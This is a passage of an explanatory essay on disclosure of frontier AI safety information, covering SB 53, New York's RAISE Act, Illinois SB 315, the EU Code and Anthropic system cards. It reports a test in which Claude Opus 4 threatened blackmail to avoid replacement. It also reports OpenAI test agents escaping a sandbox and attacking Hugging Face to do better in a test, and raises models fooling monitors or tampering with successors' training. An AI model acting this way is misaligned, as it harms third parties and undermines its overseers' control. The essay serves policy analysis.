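# How frontier AI safety information is disclosed: publication duties, records requests and outside reuse

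## The three routes and the information they carry

Frontier AI safety information is what developers, governments and researchers know about the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It covers how a model scored in tests for dangerous abilities, how it behaved when testers gave it a chance to misbehave, which safeguards surround it, and what has gone wrong since people began using it. Most of this information starts out inside the companies that train the models, known as frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training, and places heavier duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

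Outsiders get frontier AI safety information by three routes. In the mandatory channel, a law requires disclosure even if no one asks for it. In the on-request channel, any member of the public can use a legal right to request records that a public body holds. In the collaborative channel, third parties reuse, compare and check information that is already available, or contribute their own.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by having it play an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In many runs it wrote threats to expose the affair. Outsiders know this because Anthropic published the result, before SB 53 was in force. If Anthropic had not published it, outsiders might have found out in one of three ways. A publication law might have required Anthropic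 to disclose the result, if the law's wording covered that kind of test. A journalist might have requested a government body's records, but this would have worked only if Anthropic had told the government or a government tester had seen the same behaviour. Or an outside group might have built a similar test, run it on the released model, and let other groups try to repeat the result.

Anthropic reported the threats in a system card, which a developer publishes when it releases a model to describe the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. In an incident report, a developer tells a government body that something has gone wrong, often after the model's release. US state laws call the reportable events critical safety incidents, and the EU AI Act has its own category, the serious incident. A developer would have to report to California if it lost control of a model and someone was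 injured as a result. Research access gives outsiders permission and the technical means to test a model or inspect a developer's records beyond what ordinary users can do. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, access to test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. Such access can produce facts that the developer did not have.

### Three generations of transparency policy

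*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) sorts American transparency law into three generations. It compares eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen American and three international, from company accounts to school report cards, to find out whether making an organisation publish facts about itself changes what it does. The book predates frontier AI, so anything its scheme implies about frontier AI developers is an analogy.

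Right-to-know laws came first. They open up government itself, with the general aim of informing the public and guarding against arbitrary official action. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required federal agencies to publish their rules, give reasons and let people comment. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave "any person" a right to ask for agency records, with exceptions, and laws of the 1970s opened the meetings of advisory committees and regulatory commissions. This first generation of laws therefore includes more than the on-request channel, which covers only disclosures that begin with a request.

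Fifteen years after the Freedom of Information Act passed, the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found that 82 percent of requests came from businesses, 9 percent from the press and 1 percent from individuals or public interest groups. The businesses mostly wanted information about other businesses. AI is a competitive industry, so a developer has reason to worry that rivals will request the information it gives to a public body.

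Targeted transparency is a different instrument. Here the law makes an organisation, usually a company, collect particular facts, put them into a standard form and publish them, because legislators want a particular result (fewer rollover deaths, say). It has precursors in the food labels of 1906 and the company accounts that Congress required after the crash of 1929, but it became common only in the 1980s and 1990s. Fung and colleagues counted 133 federal rules of this kind between 1996 and 2005. On their account every such policy needs five things:

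- a specific purpose
- specified disclosers
- a defined scope of information
- a defined structure for the information, and a vehicle to carry it
- an enforcement mechanism

A law that requires frontier developers to publish safety documents belongs in this generation, and the structure of the disclosures is likely to be a problem. Shoppers can compare two boxes of cereal because both labels use the same units, but readers can't compare two developers this way if each designs its own tests and describes them in its own words. Disclosers also fight over scope. Nutrition labelling rules exempted fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, although Americans spent about half their food budget there. Fung and colleagues conclude from such bargains that full disclosure does not exist in public policy, only degrees of partial transparency. A threshold in an AI law, whether set in operations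 or in dollars, likewise determines which developers are exempt from disclosure.

Fung, Graham and Weil's third generation of transparency, technology-enabled collaborative transparency, was still mostly a forecast in 2007. Their chapter *Toward Collaborative Transparency* opens with SARS. In late 2002, villagers and health workers in Guangdong Province spread word of a strange respiratory illness by email, phone and chatroom, while the Chinese government denied that it existed. Private trackers of infectious disease, such as ProMED-mail, picked up these messages. The World Health Organization's rules allowed it to respond only to alerts from governments, but it pressed the Chinese government for information anyway. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, after the government acknowledged the outbreak. The alert came too late, and the disease reached thirty countries and killed 774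 people. The member states then changed the rules so that the WHO could also respond to citizens' messages.

This differs from targeted transparency mainly in the source of the data. Users supply and pool much of it themselves, whereas a targeted policy relies on regulators or on disclosers reporting about themselves. Users can also search and rearrange the data to fit their own questions. None of the examples was presented as a finished case. One of the nearest was Scorecard, a website launched in 1998 that added information on toxicity and exposure to the federal figures on toxic releases and let users search by zip code. Scorecard had all the gaps in the official data, so it had nothing on factories that the law exempted from reporting. Anyone who builds a database from system cards will have the same problem.

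Liars can contribute to pooled information too. In 2000, a fake earnings report about Lucent Technologies, a telecoms company, cut its market value by $7 billion. Anonymous claims that a model has done something terrible therefore need checking.

Fung and colleagues see the generations as complementary and think hybrids are likely. This fits AI reasonably well, since outside checks usually depend on claims the developer has already made.

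### The same three parts in Spain, nearly

Open-government practice, in which public bodies publish their data and invite citizens to use it, has a three-part division that looks almost identical. The town council of Santa Pola, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, sets it out in the preamble to its *Ordenanza de transparencia, acceso a la información y reutilización* (2017). Active transparency is what the council publishes without being asked: its organisation, senior officials, contracts, budget and planning decisions. Passive transparency is the right of access to information, which any person has regardless of citizenship or residence. Collaborative transparency is the reuse of public information.

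Santa Pola probably took the scheme from a common template, since the ordinance of another town, Dénia, uses nearly the same words. The most likely candidate is the model ordinance on transparency, access and reuse from Spain's federation of municipalities and provinces (FEMP), which approved it on 27 May 2014, according to FEMP's *Código de Buen Gobierno* (2015).

Reuse has always been somewhat separate from publication and access. The national statute, BOE's *Ley 19/2013, de transparencia, acceso a la información pública y buen gobierno* (2013), covers publication and access, and the preamble in its consolidated text refers to a separate 2007 law for reuse. Yet the statute also lists reuse among the general principles of active publicity (BOE, 2015). FEMP later split these subjects between two model ordinances. Its 2023 ordinance focuses on active publicity and the right of access, according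 to Diputació de Barcelona's *FEMP aprova nova ordenança tipus de transparència pública* (2023), while the articles on reuse appear in its data governance ordinance, *Ordenanza tipo del gobierno del dato* (2024).

So the same labels cover different things. Spanish active publicity concerns public bodies and the entities that depend on them, whereas targeted transparency is aimed mostly at private companies. Private firms that deliver Santa Pola's public services must give the council information, but only so that the council can meet its own duties. Reuse in Santa Pola means taking what the council has released, unlike villagers reporting an epidemic, who supply information themselves. This reuse is subject to conditions, and the council can fine people who break them and bar them from reusing documents for one to five years.

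In *Infotopia*, Fung (2013) later used different categories, distinguishing information on demand, "naked government" (his unflattering name for governments that release large amounts of data about themselves) and targeted transparency. He did not give collaboration a separate category.

| Scheme | Published without a request | Released on request | Reused or added by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
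| Fung and colleagues | Targeted transparency, mostly from companies; also government rules and meetings, under right-to-know laws | Government records, under right-to-know laws | Collaborative transparency, including users' own data |
| Ayuntamiento de Santa Pola | Active transparency, from public bodies | Passive transparency, from public bodies | Collaborative transparency, meaning reuse of public information |
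| Fung | Naked government; targeted transparency | Information on demand | No separate category |

The disagreement over who must disclose matters more for AI than the disagreement over categories. Fung regards the narrow reach of freedom of information laws as their most critical limitation, because they cover government records, while the facts citizens most need are often about private organisations. Frontier developers are private companies, so a records request reaches their safety information mainly where a public body has obtained a copy or made its own findings.

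### From disclosure to changed conduct

Publishing a fact does nothing by itself, and the most useful part of *Full Disclosure* is arguably its account of what has to happen next. Fung and colleagues call this the action cycle. It links disclosers with users, who may be customers, investors, residents, voters or anyone else with a stake:

1. A policy compels the discloser to release information that it would otherwise have held back or released selectively.
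2. Users notice the information, understand it, and revise their view of the product or organisation.
3. Users act differently. They buy something else, sell their shares, or organise a campaign.
4. The discloser notices the change and works out what it means for its own interests.
5. The discloser alters its product or practice.

A disclosure policy can complete the cycle and still miss its purpose. Suppose a food label is meant to reduce heart disease, and shoppers respond by choosing cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. In this framework's terms, the policy has had an effect without being effective. Similarly, an AI developer that gets bad press for an alarming test result could stop running the test instead of fixing the model.

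Most failures happen earlier, when users should be taking in the information. People settle for decisions that are good enough and ignore facts that take effort to find. Fung and colleagues therefore ask whether new information becomes "embedded" in people's existing decision-making routines, and they name three conditions for this. Users must think the information is valuable for their own goals, receive it in a form and at a time that fit how they choose, and be able to understand it.

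American rules on workplace chemicals fail on more than one of these. Since 1983, employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous substances. One study the authors cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Even workers who understood every line could do little about the hazards except change jobs or persuade a manager to buy different chemicals.

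A system card is a technical document, and many of its readers have no decision to make that depends on it. If the danger is that a model might help somebody build a weapon, the possible victims may not be customers, and they cannot protect themselves by switching to another chatbot. The market version of the cycle is therefore weak here. The political version may work better. Fung and colleagues describe how community groups used figures on mortgage lending to press banks into serving neighbourhoods they had avoided. For frontier AI, the corresponding users would be intermediaries such as journalists, research groups and legislative staff, along with any corporate customers large enough to ask questions. Disclosure laws seldom name such readers. Most define the audience as the public, which allows for unexpected users but does not require anyone to design the document for a particular reader.

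The cycle can be shortened when managers anticipate users' reactions. The American Prospect, reviewing the book, pointed out that expecting bad publicity or lost revenue can be enough to make an organisation fix a problem. This benefit is hard to observe, because a problem that a developer corrects before publication leaves little trace in what it publishes. The firmest evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct comes from older fields, including restaurant hygiene and toxic pollution.

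### Who receives the information

Users often can't see what the discloser releases, although the action cycle assumes they can. Frontier AI safety information has three audiences: the public, a government body, and vetted outsiders such as a testing group with research access. A legal duty to report may serve only the government body, in which case the law can work as written without informing the public.

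American car safety is a familiar example of this arrangement. After a run of deaths from tyre blowouts and rollovers, Congress made manufacturers gather consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports and submit them to the federal government every quarter. Fung and colleagues describe the aim as warning car owners early about possible defects. But the filings go to the regulator, and owners depend on what the regulator does with them.

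There are decent reasons for keeping some reports from the public. A detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for the next person. US agencies made a similar argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they took down thousands of web pages on subjects such as accidents and emergency plans at factories that handle dangerous materials. They said terrorists could piece the information together. Fung and colleagues accept that security was part of the motive, but think politics and bureaucratic instinct were too. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive applies in a given case, because they would need the withheld material to judge.

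Information also moves between audiences. Once a public body holds a developer's report, a member of the public may be able to obtain it on request, unless an exemption (a legal ground for withholding a record) applies. A regulator, legislature, prosecutor or court can use its own powers to demand documents from a developer. Such an official demand gives the public no right to see the documents, although a hearing or lawsuit may make some of them public. Vetted outsiders can publish what they find, as far as the terms of their access allow.

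### Disclosure and accountability

The legal and political literature distinguishes transparency from accountability, though people often treat them as the same thing. The usual reference is *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens complains that accountability has become a dustbin for good intentions, and he defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

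This happens in stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, particularly after a failure, gives reasons. The forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and then passes judgment. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, uses much the same sequence.

Some scholars hold that the last part is not essential and that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information, with no commitment. But he prefers the looser word "consequences", since an ombudsman often has no formal power to punish and can still be very effective at getting wrongs corrected. Consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. They can also come from a body other than the forum that did the questioning,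 as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Disclosure supplies at most the information that the first stage needs. Bovens explicitly excludes information that an actor gives to the general public with no particular forum in view. Anthropic's account of the blackmail test is an example, since the company chose to publish it and addressed it to everyone. Readers could ask questions, but the company had no duty to answer them. Newspapers could judge what they read, and bad press counts as a consequence on Bovens's definition, but this falls well short of a relation in which somebody is entitled to an explanation.

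An incident report to a state office comes closer, even if the public never sees it. The developer has an obligation and the office is a definite forum, but whether the office can demand answers and impose penalties depends on the statute. A testing group with research access tends to be in the audit office's position. It can find a problem and question the developer about it, but it needs a regulator, a court or the developer's customers to impose consequences.

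## Laws that require developers to publish safety documents

California was the first American state to make frontier developers publish safety documents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the largest developers already published such documents voluntarily, but says some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or too thin to protect the public.

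SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down, adopt safety protocols before training it and submit to annual outside audits. SB 53 dropped all three requirements, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators also removed requirements to disclose details of testing. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the remaining approach as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then verify the claims. However, the publication rules don't require any official to check a document before it appears.

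### Who has to publish

SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even if the developer began with an existing model. Most of the safety-related duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as large because of its parent company's revenue. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million for the first time stays in the lighter category until the following year.

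Legislators set these thresholds to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in the law's findings that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too. As training methods improve, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

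The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
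- evaded the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes a model that merely helps a human hacker. It also excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, such as fraud or damage to users' mental health.

The blackmail test on Claude Opus 4 is a borderline case under SB 53. The law's list includes extortion without human oversight, but threatening one fictional engineer falls far short of 50 casualties. Anthropic would have had to summarise the result only if the test formed part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, for instance from loss of control, and it is largely up to the developer to decide whether a test does.

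### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website and then comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- working national and international standards, and industry best practice, into the framework
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model reaches them
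- applying safeguards in response to the tests
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
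- running internal governance that makes these things happen
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight

SB 53 specifies the topics a safety framework must cover but lets each company decide what to write about them, so two developers can both comply with frameworks that readers can't compare. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, how much detail California should expect is still undecided.

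The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. No official has to approve the justification, and the new version can be in use for weeks before anyone outside the company sees it.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this is information a buyer would expect to find on a product page, and hardly any of it concerns danger.

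Only large frontier developers must add the four summaries that provide the transparency report's safety content. These cover the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the transparency report. SB 53 sets no minimum length for a summary and doesn't require the developer to publish the tests themselves.

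### Redactions, false statements and penalties

A published safety document could reveal trade secrets to rivals if it describes training or testing in detail, and it could show attackers how to get past a safeguard. SB 53 therefore lets a developer make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

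The developer makes this judgement alone, and outsiders can't check it without the missing text. The five-year rule helps a little because it preserves evidence the state's attorney general could seek in a lawsuit.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule covers blog posts and conference talks as well as the documents the law requires. The voluntary parts of a system card therefore carry some legal weight, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to cut them.

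A large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, breaks the rule on false statements or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company just over the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish a truthful basic report.

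A third objection is that these laws may violate the First Amendment, which limits a state's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. A model's release date easily fits that description, but a developer's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe is low is harder to call uncontroversial.

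In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California declined to apply the lenient test to a state law that made social media platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional, and California later settled. A developer could argue that a catastrophic-risk assessment is also a forced opinion on a disputed subject. California could reply that test results are facts about a product and that developers choose their own thresholds and wording. That reply seems stronger for test scores than for overall judgments about risk.

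xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised compelled speech and trade secrets together in December 2025, when it sued over a separate California law on disclosing training data. Safety assessments raise somewhat different issues, and how the precedents apply to them remains unsettled. SB 53 has a severability clause, so a ruling against the risk summaries need not bring down the rest.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

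New York first passed a stricter law than California's, then amended it to bring the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment dropped a threshold based on computing and adopted California's threshold of $500 million in revenue. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

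The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53's lists of required contents almost word for word. In one potentially important difference, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and, as Pozza and colleagues point out, can make rules. It could therefore define "in detail", whereas California's agencies can mostly only recommend changes. Large developers must also file a statement with the office identifying their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.

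Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework from 1 January 2028. The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). On a plain reading, the basic report is therefore due a year before the framework. The risk summaries depend on assessments made under a framework, so they will probably contain little until 2028.

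Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to help outsiders verify claims about models. This makes the summaries slightly easier to compare, though software can't reconcile tests that measure different things. Large developers must also hire independent auditors and publish redacted versions of the audit reports.

In the European Union, developers give the fullest document to a regulator. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, a model report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

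The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and model report only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act does require a public summary of training data, but that summary mainly concerns copyright and contains little information about danger.

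| Law and document | Audience | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: framework | Public | In force; changes within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| SB 53: summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
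| RAISE: framework and transparency report | Public | From January 2027, with SB 53's timing | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| SB 315: framework | Public | From January 2028; changes within 30 days | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315: transparency report | Public | Before or at deployment | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| EU Code: full model report | AI Office | By the time the model reaches the EU market | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
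| EU Code: summaries | Public, where necessary | No fixed date | As above |

In the United States, readers can hold a company to the text it publishes, but they see only what the company chose to summarise. The EU's AI Office sees more and can impose far larger fines than the American laws allow, but everyone else has to trust that it has read the company's report properly.

The three state statutes have similar enough publication duties that one carefully written framework could probably satisfy them all. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the statutes as built on the same core template. Companies have still complained that state laws leave them with a patchwork of obligations, and some want Congress to override them. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also use the word "patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The complaint would be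 stronger if more states wrote their own definitions. California and Illinois have already applied the same reasoning within their borders by barring cities and counties from setting rival rules.

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but one that President Trump signed in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to draft a preemption bill.

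When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still described California's law as an experiment that could inform federal policy. The dispute is therefore unresolved, and the state duties stand until Congress or a court displaces them.

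### Claude Opus 5.5 against California's list

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is a good test of SB 53 because it is detailed and comes from a company that publishes a lot. Anthropic ran its risk tests under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53.

The product facts are easy to check. The date and website are on the card's cover. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists the main uses as long jobs such as moving codebases, auditing software and analysing finances. Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, and lets biology researchers apply for wider access if the safeguards obstruct their work. Users who run into these restrictions can confirm they exist.

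Anthropic's risk findings are harder to check. It treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons (its CB-1 level) but not novel ones (CB-2). It reports no sign that the model can develop new offensive cyber capabilities. It also judges that the model is far from being able to replace its research staff, and says internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI. It reports a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

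Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before release. METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, reports that it had access for ten business days, used five tasks and received no payment (METR, 2026). It looked at whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

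| Item | Status under SB 53 | Anthropic's disclosure | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website and release date | Required | anthropic.com, 22 September 2026 | Anyone can check |
| Contact route, languages, types of output | Required | Routine entries, a line or so each | Any user can check |
| Intended uses | Required | Long coding, auditing and analysis tasks | Customers' accounts, which Anthropic collected |
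| Restrictions on use | Required | Limits on cybersecurity and biology work | Users can observe many of them |
| Chemical and biological risk | Required | CB-1 but not CB-2 | None from METR |
| Automated AI research | Required if the framework treats it as a catastrophic risk | No sustained doubling of pace | METR tested this; Anthropic calls the external findings consistent |
| Misalignment | Required | Risk is low | None from METR |
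| Cyberattacks | Required for attacks without human oversight; otherwise arguably voluntary | No sign of novel offensive capabilities | None from METR |
| Role of third parties | Required | External testing before release | METR published its own terms |
| Other steps under the framework | Required | Same biological safeguards as on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | None from METR |
| Child safety, elections, political bias, users' wellbeing | Voluntary | Results mostly close to the previous model's | None from METR |

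Some of the voluntary material is unflattering, which makes it more credible. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it compared when tested as an agent without the extra protections applied in production. The model also got worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations in long conversations. It isn't clear that SB 53 would have required Anthropic to publish either result.

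The most serious required finding, however, is a one-word rating. In the preceding card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A reader who saw only the September card might take "low" as reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a long public document, sets out the argument behind the rating claim by claim and lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

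Outside readers have also questioned whether the tests can still measure the risk. One is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards at length. His post on the July 2026 model, *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, with models now scoring at or near the top, and that the company was "going on vibes". Developers can comply with SB 53 by summarizing either an expert judgement or a measurement.

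Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which predates SB 53, is much thinner. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published a card of about six pages about three weeks later. TechCrunch reported that outside experts found the card sparse and that it did not mention Google's own safety framework. Google later added more information. SB 53 would now require Google to publish the card, including the four summaries, on or before the day of deployment.

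SB 53 might not require many more pages, since a few accurate sentences could count as a summary. Google had also called the March release experimental. A company might argue that a preview is not a deployment, because the law excludes sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. That argument would be weak for a preview open to ordinary users.

### Models used only inside the company

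SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. A company that trains a model and gives it only to its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report on it, however capable the model is. New York and Illinois define deployment in nearly the same way.

Developers use their most advanced models to build the next ones. A misaligned model with access to the training process could tamper with safety research or corrupt its successor's training data. This harm could begin months before any system card is due, even if no outside customers use the model.

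Some mandatory disclosures do cover internal use. The published framework must explain the company's general approach to managing risks from it. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Under New York's version, the state's new office must agree to any other schedule a developer requests. The EU Code calls for a description of how a model has been and will be used, including in developing other models, but this goes into the report for the AI Office.

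Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither California's law nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use to disclose. They propose a list. It covers any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Their four categories ask for fairly concrete things:

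- On capabilities, how the internal model relates to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to it.
- On usage, which tasks it does, whether it works without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- On safety mitigations, which monitoring is in place, and whether the company has checked if the model can fool it.
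- On governance, who has access, which uses are off limits, and what the company plans to do if the model behaves worryingly.

Capability scores would be due with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

The usage figures seem to be the most valuable part. If the share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in a year, a legislator could understand that without knowing how to read a benchmark. Developers already release a little information of this kind. Anthropic has said that its Mythos model was in wide internal use late in its development, and reported an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview.

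The objections to disclosure are stronger for unreleased models than for released ones. If a company disclosed a change in how it allocates computing, rivals could infer that a new model is coming and might speed up their own work. A description of the company's monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads it. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public high-level or delayed summaries, and sharing the details with regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. They admit that a company's reputation could still suffer if outsiders dislike what they find.

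The compromise is sensible on security, but it could leave the public with statements as general as those in today's frameworks. The proposal also comes from a workshop paper, and no regulator has yet shown that it could act on the answers. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* voluntarily meets part of the proposal, with sections on unreleased models, monitoring of internal use and the review before internal deployment.

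### When a developer weakens its own commitments

SB 53 requires large developers to keep the commitments in their frameworks but lets them change those commitments. The clearest case so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped a pledge, included in earlier versions, to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

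The same rewrite introduced the regular Risk Reports, so Anthropic began disclosing more about its risks while promising less about how it would respond to them. Readers could see both changes because the company published the new policy. If the pledge had been in a framework under SB 53, Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general could have sued over a breach of the old pledge while it was in force, but could not have stopped the company from changing it. But Anthropic has a separate framework for SB 53, so it can revise the RSP without necessarily changing the document it can be penalized for breaching.

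A law that fines companies for breaking their own rules may also encourage them to write looser ones. A company that promises to stop training at a given test score risks a fine that it could avoid by promising only to "consider appropriate measures". New York's office could counter this by insisting on detail. In California, the pressure has to come mainly from readers who notice vague commitments.

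Smaller changes are easier to miss. Version 3.3 of the RSP changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from whether a model could significantly help people trying to cause harm to whether it can substitute for scarce human experts. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, considers the new threshold strictly harder to meet and therefore a weakening of the policy. He also notes that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might conceivably cover such a label if it concerned the statutory framework, but the good-faith exemption would make a case hard to win.

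The new wording has already affected a release decision. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5.5 card that the model falls short of CB-2 partly because its weaknesses limit how well it can substitute for scarce human expertise.

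## Incident reports to governments, and what the public sees of them

Unlike a system card, an incident report goes to a government body, and it can cover something that went wrong in testing months before a release. The developer has to notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition and file the report by the deadline. Officials can then share the report with each other, and in California they must eventually compile an anonymised summary.

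In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, but OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office about it.

### How the Hugging Face breach became public

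While OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, the agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to do better in the test. The dates come from Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
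| 9 July | An agent gets out of OpenAI's test environment | Apparently nobody |
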